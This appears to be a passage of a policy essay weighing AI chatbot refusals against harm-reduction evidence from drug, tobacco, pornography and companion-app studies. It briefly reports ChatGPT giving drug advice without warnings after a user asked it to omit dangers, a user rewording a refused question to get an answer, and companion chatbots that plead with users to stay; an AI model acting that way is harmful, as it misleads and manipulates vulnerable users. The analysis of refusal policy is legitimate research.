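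An outside evaluator is a better judge of harm than the company itself, though light cigarettes show that even an official test can mislead people if it measures the wrong thing. The Federal Trade Commission's machines tested the cigarettes, but the harm depended on how people smoked them. BAT even sold a brand, Barclay, whose design made the machines' readings too low. Scoring a chatbot's replies for safety has the same weakness, because a companion chatbot could give a thousand harmless replies to someone who has stopped seeing his friends.

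A joint study by OpenAI and MIT, which Elgan cites, looked at users instead. It found that people who used chatbots more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on AI and less sociable, though this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. OpenAI would not have published the study if it wanted only flattering results.

A 2009 American law lets a company advertise a tobacco product as lower-risk only if the product benefits the population as a whole, including people who don't use tobacco. The test therefore covers whether the company is recruiting new users. Philip Morris USA quotes the rule in *Defendants' Motion for Vacatur* (2011), where it argues that the new law made a court's own ban on "light" labels unnecessary.

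A less harmful product can reduce total harm even if it attracts new users. Suppose a nicotine pouch does a tenth of the harm of smoking, and ten smokers switch to it completely. Harm falls by the equivalent of nine smokers, and it would take 90 new users who would not otherwise have used nicotine to cancel that gain. But if the ten smokers keep smoking and use pouches as well, harm doesn't fall, and every new user adds to it.

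OpenAI's plan to offer erotica to adults raised the same issue. Sam Altman said that better safety systems let the company "safely relax" its restrictions, so a real safeguard became the reason for entering a new market. Becher suspects a financial motive, noting that in December 2025 OpenAI had annual revenue of about $13 billion and had committed to spend $1 trillion over five years. Hundreds of sites already offered sexual chatbots, and ChatGPT might have reduced harm by drawing adults away from those with weaker safeguards. It would also have offered an erotic chatbot to many people who had only wanted help with their work. OpenAI later dropped the plan, so nobody found out which effect would have been larger.

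### Commercial reasons to refuse

A profit motive doesn't make a product harmful. Companies make money from seat belts and nicotine gum, and a smoker who switches to snus benefits whatever BAT hoped to gain from him. BAT's *20 Years of Smokeless Products* points out that Sweden uses about as much tobacco per person as the rest of the European Union but has the lowest smoking rate, at 5.4 per cent, and the lowest death rate from lung cancer. Peeters and Gilmore report that critics doubt that snus deserves the credit. Only 5 per cent of Swedish men who smoked quit by using it, and smoking among Swedish women fell by half over 20 years although few of them took it up. BAT's interest in the answer doesn't settle this dispute about the evidence. *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* (2016) warns that campaigners can also do damage if they treat all tobacco products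 as equally dangerous.

Prohibition can also be good for business. The European ban of 1992 kept snus away from smokers in most of Europe but left cigarettes on sale. Peeters and Gilmore found very few documents in which the industry opposed the ban. The big cigarette companies had no snus to sell in Europe at the time, and the ban protected them from a safer competitor.

Fear of lawsuits can also keep a safer product off the market. Cigarette companies tried for decades to develop a "safe" cigarette, but their efforts faded in the 1980s, partly for technical reasons. According to Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), who studied how the industry tried to influence the 2001 Institute of Medicine report, company lawyers also feared that selling a safer brand would imply that the other brands were less safe, creating liability for those brands.

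AI companies have similar commercial reasons to refuse. A chatbot that discusses drugs or sex may alarm investors and business customers, and the people who want those conversations may not bring in enough money to make up for it. So in addition to the four questions, a company that refuses should be asked whether it has tried to find out what happens to the people it turns away.

The law gives an AI company little reason to look for harm caused by refusals. If an answer contributes to a death, the logs record what the chatbot said, and the family can sue. The company may never hear of a death that a refusal contributed to, because the person consulted a forum or a friend afterwards. Nelson's parents are suing over the advice ChatGPT gave him in 2025. They would have had a much weaker case if he had died in 2023, after it refused his question about kratom.

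## What harm reduction and prohibition have achieved in public health

Coroners record overdose deaths under any drug policy, so governments can learn more than an AI company can about people who were refused help. Researchers have used such records to compare places that did and didn't offer help, and to see what happened after a drug became harder to get.

Few of these comparisons are experiments. Armendariz (2026), in *Do Drug Consumption Rooms Reduce Drug-Related Hospitalizations?*, points out that researchers can't turn drug users away from a service to see what happens to them. They mostly compare places or periods instead, so they can mistake the effect of some other change for the effect of a policy. The biggest such change in North America was the arrival of illicit fentanyl, which raised deaths in one state after another.

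### Clean needles and methadone

Needle exchange, the best-known form of harm reduction, has a more mixed record than its reputation suggests, with results that look better for HIV than for hepatitis C. Armendariz cites an estimate from a mathematical model that Swiss harm reduction policies prevented about 15,900 HIV infections and 5,400 AIDS deaths among people who inject drugs. The model covers several policies together, so it can't isolate the effect of needle exchange.

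*Effectiveness of Interventions for Prevention of Common Infections Among Opioid Users*, a review of earlier reviews, tentatively concludes that needle exchange by itself does not prevent hepatitis C. In one meta-analysis it covers, which pooled five studies, people with a good supply of clean needles had a 21 per cent lower risk of infection than people with little or none, but the margin of error ran from 61 per cent lower to 61 per cent higher. In another, which pooled four studies, people who used exchanges caught hepatitis C at about twice the rate of people who didn't. Clean needles are unlikely to have caused the higher rate, because people who inject most often have the most reason to visit an exchange and also run the greatest risk of infection.

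Results also differ by region. According to *HIV control programs reduce HIV incidence but not HCV incidence*, needle programmes were associated with a 76 per cent lower risk of hepatitis C in Europe but no clear difference in North America. The study followed people who inject drugs in Haiphong, Vietnam, where new HIV infections fell but new hepatitis C infections did not. One likely reason is that a syringe contaminated with hepatitis C is 5 to 20 times as infectious as one contaminated with HIV, so people who share only occasionally can still catch hepatitis C.

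In a 2022 American study, which Armendariz summarises, Packham found that opioid deaths rose after needle exchanges opened, especially in poor rural counties, although new HIV diagnoses did not rise and may have fallen. This result weakens the pharmacy-law essay's claim that needle exchanges save lives without increasing drug use.

The evidence for *opioid agonist treatment* is much firmer. Doctors give people dependent on opioids a longer-acting opioid, such as methadone, under supervision. *Evaluating the effectiveness of concurrent opioid agonist treatment* cites a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which people outside treatment died at 2.6 times the rate of people in it, and died of overdoses at 8.1 times the rate. People who stay in treatment may have steadier lives to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit.

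An Australian study, *Opioid agonist treatment and risk of death or rehospitalization*, partly avoids this problem. It followed 8,943 people in New South Wales who had survived a hospital stay for an infection caused by injecting drugs. About 61 per cent of them moved into or out of treatment during the study, so many of the same people contributed to both sides of the comparison. The death rate was 30 per cent lower in treatment, at 1.88 per 100 person-years compared with 2.69 outside it. This difference is far smaller than the one in the meta-analysis, but these patients had already been seriously ill. A Norwegian cohort study, *Mortality, Causes of Death, and Predictors of Death*, calls the lower death rate during treatment well established and attributes it largely to fewer overdoses.

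### Supervised consumption rooms

In a supervised consumption room, people take drugs they bought elsewhere while trained staff stand by. Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2025) report in *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality* that staff at Canadian sites dealt with more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024 and recorded no deaths on the premises. Some of those people would have survived anyway, but with so many overdoses and no deaths, it is hard to doubt that the staff save lives.

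Garipy and colleagues then looked for an effect on deaths in the surrounding population and found much less. Their systematic review found six studies, all Canadian. The two best-designed studies compared areas with sites to similar areas without them, in British Columbia and Ontario, and neither found a clear province-wide difference. Some cities did better. Edmonton had about six fewer opioid deaths a month after its sites opened, but that study had no comparison group and found no real change in two smaller cities, Red Deer and Lethbridge.

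The most likely explanation is that the sites reach so few people. In Ontario they cover less than 1 per cent of the occasions when someone risks an overdose, and most people who die of an overdose are at home, using alone. A site can therefore protect everyone who uses it and still barely change the number of deaths in the province. An AI assistant could at least reach people who use drugs at home.

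Armendariz found larger effects in Switzerland, which opened the world's first consumption room in 1986. She used hospital records from 1998 to 2022 and relied on cities having opened their rooms in different years. Drug-related hospital stays fell by about 35 per cent within five kilometres of a new room. Fatal cases also fell by 35 per cent, while admissions for drug poisoning rose by a similar amount. She reads this as a sign that people who would once have died were reaching hospital alive. The effects were smaller for the newest rooms, and admissions sometimes rose near them.

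The Swiss rooms admit only adults with an addiction who live in the city or canton, and nobody may take a drug there for the first time. The rooms can therefore hardly recruit new users directly, though critics still worry that they make drug use seem more acceptable. Armendariz cites a Dutch study in which people living near new rooms reported less drug use after the rooms opened, but people don't always answer such questions truthfully.

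### Whether safety encourages risk

*Risk compensation* means taking more risks because a safety measure makes an activity seem safer. Economists often call it moral hazard, a term from insurance. It differs slightly from induced use, because someone who already takes drugs can compensate by taking a larger dose or using alone.

If a measure cuts the harm of each use by a fraction *f*, compensation cancels the benefit once total use rises by *f*/(1 − *f*). A 25 per cent rise in use cancels a 20 per cent cut in harm per use, but use would have to reach ten times its original level to cancel a 90 per cent cut. Compensation is therefore mainly a concern with weak safeguards. A warning that makes each use of a companion chatbot 5 per cent safer would not reduce total harm if it reassured people into using the chatbot about 5 per cent more.

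Risk compensation does happen in some settings. Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, trace the idea to the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that people who wear seat belts drive more dangerously. Later researchers found that any such effect was small compared with the lives seat belts save. But a 2006 study found that people with HIV more than doubled their number of sexual partners once they received effective treatment.

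Doleac and Mukherjee examined whether easier access to naloxone encourages riskier drug use. American states made the drug easier to obtain at different times, and the two economists compared cities before and after the change. Emergency-room visits involving opioids rose by 15 per cent and opioid-related thefts by 30 per cent, with no average change in deaths. In the Midwest, opioid deaths rose by 14 per cent. They concluded that easier access had led to riskier drug use, which offset the lives naloxone saved.

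Their figures combine two effects that they could not separate. One is risk compensation, since some people may take more drugs because naloxone is nearby. The other would occur even if nobody changed their habits, because people whom naloxone saves can overdose again, go back to the emergency room, and steal again to pay for drugs. Few people would count this second effect against naloxone, since it results from those people being alive.

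Three health-policy researchers replied quickly in Health Affairs with *Does Naloxone Availability Increase Opioid Abuse?* (2018), objecting to how the study measured its main variables and to what it left out. Notes on Liberty, a blog, summarises two of their points: the study dated the effects of new laws too early, and it did not account for other changes in health care. Greene, writing for emergency physicians, adds the simplest objection. Anyone revived with naloxone is supposed to go to an emergency room, so more visits may mean that the policy is working. Armendariz interpreted the rise in Swiss poisoning admissions the same way.

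Doleac and Mukherjee reanalysed parts of their data and stood by their conclusions. The final version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), keeps the main results but describes their implications more mildly. It says that naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction" and may need to be combined with other measures to reduce deaths.

Alexeev (2026) re-examined the data in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* and reported more basic faults. He could not verify where the Google search figures came from, some of the laws had the wrong dates, and the statistical tests were invalid. With a corrected design, he found no rise in emergency admissions for opioids. *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, in Filter, a magazine that favours harm reduction, adds, for example, that the crime data showed almost no opioid-related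 thefts in 2015 and that hospital data were missing for some quarters in 15 states. Alexeev told the magazine that his result was "a very precise zero".

His correction removes the best-known evidence that naloxone encourages risk-taking, but it doesn't show that naloxone laws reduce deaths. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* cites analyses in which these laws were associated with 9 to 14 per cent fewer overdose deaths. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* instead found more deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids after states passed them. Legislatures are most likely to pass naloxone laws when deaths are already climbing, so the rising deaths may have prompted the laws rather than resulted from them.

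A more direct method is to ask drug users what they do. For *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (2023), Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues interviewed 189 people in and around Melbourne about once a year, before and after they learned to use naloxone and received a supply. Average injections rose from 10 a week to 12.9. After the researchers adjusted for changes in housing, income, treatment and other circumstances, the frequency was 9 per cent lower than before, with a margin of error from 31 per cent lower to 20 per cent higher. The study therefore found no sign that people compensated for the added safety by injecting more, but it can't rule out a modest increase. An earlier review of five studies, which the paper cites, found no sign of compensation either.

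People who use opioids have a good reason not to rely on naloxone, because it reverses the effect of the opioid they have just taken and can cause miserable withdrawal. Reassurance from a chatbot has no such drawback, so an assistant that leaves out the dangers on request, as Sam Nelson asked ChatGPT to do, may well encourage risk-taking where naloxone does not.

### Smokers who switch to vaping

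E-cigarettes have the best experimental evidence of any harm reduction measure, because researchers can assign smokers to them at random. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, updated its review *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* in August 2026. The review covers 80 studies and 29,861 adults who smoked. Of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes, 8 to 10 succeed for at least six months, compared with 6 of every 100 who use patches, gum or other nicotine replacement, and about 5 who have no support or counselling alone. Cochrane is confident that nicotine e-cigarettes help more people quit than nicotine replacement does, based on 11 studies of 4,114 people. It is less sure how they compare with no support, because participants in those studies knew which help they were getting.

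Nine out of ten people who try to quit smoking with e-cigarettes still fail, so the gain is modest for any one smoker but could be large across a country with millions of smokers. Many of those who succeed go on using nicotine. An earlier edition, Cochrane's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025), reports that 54 per cent of people who used e-cigarettes to stop smoking were still using them at six months. A clinic that insisted on abstinence from nicotine would count them as failures, while a harm reducer would be satisfied if they had stopped smoking. The studies found few serious unwanted effects, but most were too short to detect harm that develops slowly.

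These trials recruited smokers, so they provide no evidence about teenagers who take up vaping without ever having smoked. They test whether a safer product helps existing users, but not how many new users it attracts. OpenAI would have the same gap in its evidence if it tested an erotic chatbot only on adults who already used one.

### Alcohol Prohibition

Americans drank less under Prohibition, at least at first. An illegal trade has no sales figures, so in 1991 the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated consumption from alcohol-related deaths, arrests and hospital records. They concluded that drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level when the ban began, then recovered to 60 or 70 per cent within several years. It stayed near that level just after repeal and took roughly another decade to recover fully, which suggests that a ban can change people's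 habits even after it ends.

Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes, also fell to a low level in the 1920s. Much of that fall came before the national ban, and Miron and Angela Dills estimated that Prohibition itself reduced cirrhosis by only about 10 to 20 per cent. Prohibition reduced drinking, but it also made some of the liquor more dangerous. Bootleggers sold industrial alcohol that the government had ordered manufacturers to poison to make it undrinkable, and it blinded or killed some drinkers.

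### The pill that became harder to crush

OxyContin is a painkiller that releases an opioid slowly over 12 hours. People who wanted the whole dose at once crushed the pill and snorted or injected it. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. This restriction was narrower than a ban because patients could still get pain relief, and in that respect it resembles a safe completion.

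Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) report in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that the new pill reduced misuse of OxyContin by about 40 per cent, as its designers intended. But heroin deaths in the United States rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people between 2010 and 2014. To find out whether the two were connected, they compared states where many people had misused OxyContin with states where few had. The two groups had nearly identical heroin death rates before 2010, but from 2011 deaths rose much faster in the states with more misuse. They estimate that the new pill may account for as much as 80 per cent of the national rise up to 2013. Total overdose deaths did not change, because the extra heroin deaths offset the lives saved.

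Researchers also surveyed 153 OxyContin users about how they had responded. A third had replaced it with another drug, usually heroin, and only 3 per cent said they had stopped taking drugs altogether.

The long-term results were worse. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison to 2017 and found no sign that the harder pill had stopped new people from becoming addicted. The number of people entering addiction treatment for the first time did not fall in the most affected states. As demand for illegal opioids grew there, dealers began to mix in fentanyl, and deaths involving cocaine also rose because some of it now contained fentanyl. A state whose exposure to the change was one standard deviation above average had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017 than it otherwise would have had.

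Some researchers put less of the blame on the new OxyContin pill. Heroin use had begun to rise before the pill was introduced in 2010. Graham, de New and colleagues, in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, found that many users first switched to Opana ER, a similar prescription painkiller, and that more of them moved to heroin after its maker changed that pill too, 18 months after the OxyContin change. Some of the deaths that earlier studies attributed to the OxyContin change were therefore due to the Opana ER change. This strengthens the main lesson that people switched to the nearest substitute, then to a more dangerous one when that disappeared.

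Most of these users were already misusing an addictive drug, and many must have been dependent on it. Someone who wants an explicit story has much less reason to go to such lengths, so the OxyContin case is a better guide to refused drug questions than to refused erotica. It shows that a restriction can fully achieve its own goal of reducing misuse of one product while total harm rises.

### Oregon's decriminalisation

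In November 2020 Oregon voters passed Measure 110, which removed criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug and directed money to treatment and harm reduction. It took effect on 1 February 2021. The rate of fatal overdoses rose by about 50 per cent that year, and treatment services did not grow fast enough to meet the need. In 2024 the legislature made possession a crime again, effective 1 September and punishable by up to 180 days in jail, according to Portland State University's *With drug possession re-criminalization looming, PSU researchers study impacts of Measure 110* (2024).

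Oregon's decriminalization of drug possession is an imperfect test of harm reduction, because removing a penalty does not make a drug safer, and the services that might have done so were slow to arrive. Critics treat it as proof that permissive drug policies kill people, but researchers disagree about whether it caused any deaths.

Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?*, compared Oregon with a mix of other states weighted to match its earlier record, and estimated that decriminalisation caused 181 extra deaths in 2021, an increase of 23 per cent. Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, objected that fentanyl had spread across the country from east to west and took hold in Oregon in the first half of 2021, just as decriminalisation took effect. When they adjusted for this, using fentanyl's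 share of the drug samples that police sent to laboratories, the effect disappeared. Their estimate for the first two years ranged from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more. Corey Davis, who led another study that found no effect, told Axios (2023) that overdoses were also up in Idaho, Nevada and Nebraska.

Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026), in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, think that adjusting for fentanyl's share of police drug samples may have hidden a real effect of decriminalization. Suppose police in one county send in 20 samples of fentanyl and 80 of other drugs, so fentanyl's share is 20 per cent. After possession is decriminalized, they make fewer arrests and send in 20 samples of each. Fentanyl's share rises to 50 per cent, although there is no more of it on the street. An analyst who adjusts for the share will then attribute to fentanyl deaths that the law may have caused.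 When Hall and colleagues used other measures of fentanyl, they still found an increase in deaths. They estimate about 1,186 extra deaths in Oregon from 2021 to 2023, and 1,895 in Washington State, where a court had struck down the drug possession law.

The Washington figure is hard to interpret because the state made possession a misdemeanour in July 2021, five months after the court's decision, so most of the three years came after that change. ACSH's *On Oregon's "Failed Experiment"* describes another 2026 study, which looked for when the trend in each state's death rate changed and concluded that decriminalisation was not the main cause. The evidence from Oregon so far does not support calling decriminalisation either harmless or a disaster.

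### What made the successes work

The most successful harm reduction measures remove a harm that is separate from what people want. HIV is no part of heroin's appeal, so a clean needle can prevent infection without taking away the drug. Smokers want nicotine, and a vape supplies it without the smoke. Likewise, a man who asks an AI assistant about combining two drugs loses nothing he wanted when he learns that the combination can stop his breathing. With a companion chatbot, the harm may lie in the attachment itself, which is what the user wants. A developer could still remove features she has no use for, such as messages that plead with her to stay.

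Harm reduction also works better when a service can limit itself to people who are already taking the risk. Swiss consumption rooms exclude first-time users, methadone clinics treat people who are dependent, and the e-cigarette trials enrolled smokers. Staff in these settings could check who qualified, whereas an assistant has only what the user types and answers both curious and addicted people. Drug questions tend to come from people who are already thinking about drugs, but an offer of romance from a general assistant would mostly reach people who have never had a chatbot as a partner.

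Most of the providers in these studies had nothing to gain from more drug use. E-cigarette makers are an exception because they profit from every sale, but the trials measured how the product affects smokers who want to quit, not the effects of marketing it. Like a needle exchange, an AI developer has little to gain from more drug use when its assistant answers a drug question, but a developer that sells an AI companion has a financial interest in people using it.

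Public-health researchers could agree on what to count, such as infections, deaths, or smokers who had quit for six months. They have still argued for years about the effects of Oregon's drug decriminalization, even though every death was recorded. An overdose can also be counted when the person consulted an AI assistant first, but the developer doesn't learn of it, and a coroner may never look at the chat. For AI companions, nobody has settled which outcomes to record as harm.

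Of these four features, an assistant that answers drug questions clearly shares the separable harm, and it partly shares the existing users and the lack of a stake. The developer can measure the fourth, the outcome, only with help from others. A companion chatbot from the same company has none of the four in full. For drug questions, a developer could copy Armendariz's method by allowing fuller answers in some regions before others, then asking poison centres and hospitals whether their cases changed.

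## Where refused users go

Refusing users reduces harm only if they give up the activity or find a safer way to do it. If they go to a more dangerous supplier, the developer's record improves but the users are worse off.

### When permission does less harm

The comparison between the two policies depends on four quantities:

- *d*, the share of refused users who turn to another source;
- *h*ₐ, the average harm per user at that other source;
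- *h*ₛ, the average harm per user if the developer permits the activity under safeguards;
- *i*, induced use as a share of existing demand.

Take 100 people who want an AI companion. If the developer refuses them, 100 × *d* of them find one elsewhere and the rest go without. If it permits companions, all 100 stay and another 100 × *i* people join them. Leaving benefits aside, and assuming that people who go without come to no harm, permission does less harm when

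(1 + *i*) × *h*ₛ < *d* × *h*ₐ

Suppose that 80 per cent of refused users go elsewhere and that permission adds 25 per cent to the number of users. Permission then reduces total harm only if 1.25 × *h*ₛ is less than 0.8 × *h*ₐ, so the harm per user under safeguards must be below 64 per cent of the harm per user elsewhere. A developer could plausibly manage that. If only 20 per cent go elsewhere, the limit falls to 16 per cent, and the developer's companion would have to be more than six times as safe as its rivals.

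Benefits change the result because a person who gives up a companion also loses the good it did. If every user gets the same benefit *b* wherever the companion comes from, permission is better overall as long as it adds less harm than (1 + *i* − *d*) × *b*. With *d* at 0.8 and *i* at 0.25, that limit is 0.45 × *b*. With *d* at 0.2, it rises to 1.05 × *b*, because 125 people have a companion they value under permission and only 20 would under refusal. When displacement is low, refusal therefore prevents more harm but also deprives more people of the benefit. Anyone who thinks users overrate what a companion does for them will set *b* lower.

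The formula fits companions and erotic stories better than drug questions, because someone who is refused an answer about drugs still has the drugs. Suppose 100 such people are refused, and 50 read a forum and then take the drugs, 30 take them without looking any further, and 20 decide against it. Although only 50 turned to another source, all 80 who took the drugs are at risk, so the share that matters for drug questions is everyone who goes ahead. The 30 who took them uninformed may be in more danger than the 50 who read the forum.

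### Age-check laws for pornography

Nobody has measured *d* for an AI assistant. The closest case with good data comes from American pornography laws. Since 2023, 25 states have required pornography sites to verify that their users are adults. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all users in nearly all of those states, including adults. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open. For adults there, the block was much like a refusal by one leading AI company while others kept answering.

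In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) used browsing records from a changing panel of about 550,000 American adults. They compared the time people spent on the 25 most popular pornography sites in states where Pornhub had just blocked access and in states where it had not. Some users got around the block with a VPN (virtual private network), which makes a device appear to be in another place.

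| What happened to the time | Of every 100 hours before the block | Share of the 50 restricted hours |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on sites that never restricted access | 50 | – |
| Continued on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 30 | 60% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 | 20% |
| Stopped | 10 | 20% |

The first 50 hours involved no refusals, so they provide no evidence about refused users. Of the 50 hours that the restrictions did affect, about 80 per cent continued in some form. So *d* is roughly 0.8 if VPN use counts as going elsewhere, and 0.2 if only a change of supplier counts. The worked example uses these two values, which lead to very different requirements for a developer's safeguards.

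These are shares of time, which may differ from shares of people. One user in five may have stopped completely, or everyone may have cut down by a fifth. The researchers also inferred VPN use from the time that people in the affected states still spent on restricted sites. Some of these people may only have been reading Pornhub's notice about the block, but such visits should have become less common as people learned of it, and the remaining time held steady.

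The panel had other limits. Most of the devices were desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on their phones, and the software could not see private browsing. The panel included no minors, whom the laws were meant to protect. Adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. But viewing on home computers fell more in households with children, so the evidence about teenagers is mixed.

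Brown and colleagues found that almost all the time that moved went to XVideos and XNXX. They found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25, although critics of the laws had warned that users would end up on more dangerous sites. Displaced chatbot users may also go to the next best-known service, in which case the safeguards of the second- and third-largest companies matter more than those of the worst. Brown and colleagues did not study whether anyone was better or worse off, so their data cannot be used to estimate *h*ₐ.

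### Why searches and hours give different answers

A study of Google searches seems to show far more switching. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared each state that passed a law with a weighted mix of states that had not. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest complying site had fallen by 51 per cent, while searches for the largest non-complying site had risen by 48.1 per cent and searches for VPNs by 23.6 per cent.

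The 51 per cent fall and the 48.1 per cent rise have different starting points, so their similar size does not show that nearly everyone switched. If the first site used to get 1,000 searches and the second 500, the first would have lost 510 and the second gained about 240. Google Trends, the source of the data, does not publish the underlying counts. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that Google Trends reports interest on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to the peak.

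Searches also don't measure viewing directly, because someone may search for a VPN once and use it for a year, and a regular visitor can type a site's address without searching. Google Trends also infers a user's location from the internet connection, so it assigns a search made through a VPN to the VPN's apparent location. Browsing records from a panel don't have this location problem, because the company that runs the panel knows where its members live.

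The search data are still a good guide to the direction of change. Lang and colleagues checked them against estimates of actual visits and found the two moved closely together. They also think total consumption probably fell, which agrees with the 10 per cent drop in hours. But the browsing data are much better for estimating the size of *d*.

### What a chatbot user can do instead

A VPN helps a refused user only where a company's rules differ from place to place. It does not get around a refusal trained into the model, because the model refuses in every country. The largest group in the pornography data, those who used VPNs, therefore has no exact counterpart among AI users. They wanted the material enough to take some trouble to get it, so many would probably have switched to XVideos if VPNs had not existed. Switching alone would then have given a *d* between 0.2, if none of them had switched,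 and 0.8, if all of them had. The figure for a chatbot could lie anywhere in that range, or outside it.

The easiest thing for a refused user to do is ask again. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied this without running an experiment. Chatbot output is partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it. Kireyev searched public conversation logs for nearly identical requests that had received both responses, then checked whether the user sent another message.

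In seven of the thirteen sets of conversations that gave precise results, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. In the other six, it had no clear effect. Simply comparing refused users with everyone else would have exaggerated the effect, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the answer. With the model Koala-13b, refused users were 21 points less likely to continue, but the gap shrank to about 3 points once Kireyev compared similar requests. The models are old, some from 2023, and the users were mostly enthusiasts and testers, so other people may react differently.

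In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78 per cent of the messages users sent after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. Sam Nelson eventually did something similar when he reworded his question about Xanax.

A log of this kind ends when the user leaves, so it doesn't record whether he went to a rival assistant, tried a forum or stopped looking. It can also overstate how many users stay. By Kireyev's measure, Nelson would count as having carried on after the refusal in 2023, because he typed one more line before he closed the tab.

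Many people have access to another assistant. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 170 active users had used an average of 2.83 AI chat services each, which suggests that trying a second one is easy for them. Whether it helps depends on the second company's rules. If all the large developers refused the same request, *d* would probably fall, but refused users could still turn to a downloadable model. These models run on the user's own computer, and their makers can't take them back or make them stricter later. Even a law that bound every company would not remove the models people have already downloaded.

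### Moving a companion to another service

The best accounts of people changing AI services come from users who lost a companion or saw it change. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people in relationships with general-purpose chatbots, surveyed 43, and analysed about 41,900 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about such relationships. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users found their companions no longer behaved as before. Many interviewees moved their companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini or the French assistant Le Chat, and one moved a companion to a model on a home computer.

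They usually moved the companion by copying its saved memories and instructions into the new service. One interviewee reported that the companion on Grok "still says all the same things", though a little less poetically. Several praised Grok for having fewer restrictions. For them, *h*ₐ may be higher than the harm they faced on ChatGPT, since they left partly to escape its safeguards.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises Banks's earlier study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that its developer shut down. Many of them grieved, and they often tried to recreate the companion on another platform. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) examines 3,292 Reddit posts by people who described romantic or sexual relationships with AI. When a company tightened its rules, posters commonly asked for or recommended alternatives with looser moderation,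 and several had left one company's product without giving up AI companions.

None of this gives a value for *d*. People who give up on AI companions have little reason to stay in a forum about them or volunteer for an interview, so these studies mostly cover those who carried on. Researchers also can't use the Reddit posts to track anyone from one service to the next, because about 90 per cent of the people who posted did so only once.

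Some users also believe that a companion can't be moved, because a copy on another service would be someone else. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), which examines the campaign to save GPT-4o, a user said of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Other users believe the companion stays the same after a move. One person quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) said, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid", a companion app. Strong attachment can therefore lead some users to work hard to move a companion, while others see no point in trying.

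All of these people already had a companion. The woman who asks a chatbot to become her partner does not have one yet, so she loses less if it refuses, and she may be less determined to look elsewhere. But she already knows what she wants and could download a dedicated companion app in a few minutes.

Most users of general assistants seem not to start out looking for a companion. All 13 people whom Lee and colleagues interviewed said they first used the chatbot for something else: help with job applications, advice about work, or someone to write stories with. If the assistant had declined to become romantic, some of them might never have had an AI partner anywhere. This suggests that *i* could be large when a general assistant permits romance, and that *d* is lower before an attachment forms than afterwards. A developer that permits companions for a year and then bans them may therefore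 face both a high *i* and a high *d*, because many of the users it sends to its rivals will have formed their attachments on its own assistant.

### Where users of one app went

One survey measured where people went after losing an AI tool. Slingshot AI withdrew Ash, its free app for emotional support, from the United Kingdom in January 2026 because it was unclear how regulators would classify the app. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) asked former users which source of support they had relied on most since then.

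| Main source of support after Ash | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT | 27% |
| No support | 26% |
| Friends, family or partner | 16% |
| Private therapist or counsellor | 8% |
| Other mental health or well-being apps | 5% |
| National Health Service | 5% |

The remaining respondents relied on books, forums, support groups and other sources. If only another app or chatbot counts as an alternative supplier, *d* was about a third. With induced use at 25 per cent, Ash's return would have reduced harm only if Ash did less than roughly a quarter as much harm per user as the replacements. If every kind of support counts, *d* was about three quarters, but then *h*ₐ must also cover people who turned to a friend or a therapist, some of whom may have been better off.

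The survey also suggests that people who go without support may come to harm. Among those who had sought no support, 57 per cent said their well-being over the past month had been worse than usual, compared with 42 per cent of all respondents. Losing Ash may have made them feel worse, or people who were already low may have been less able to look for help.

These figures need a good deal of caution. Only 5.3 per cent of the people invited replied, and they had used Ash much more than those who didn't reply. Slingshot AI ran the survey and has an interest in showing that its users suffered without the app. Losing a whole service also differs from having one request refused, since a refused user can still use the assistant for other things. A few former users mentioned using a VPN to keep access to Ash, which worked because the company had withdrawn it from only one country.

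### After a refused drug question

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured where people turn after a chatbot refuses a question about drugs, a gap acknowledged in the pharmacy-law essay. Kireyev studied refusals but could not see where people went afterward. Stamatis and colleagues asked people where they went, but none of those people had been refused an answer.

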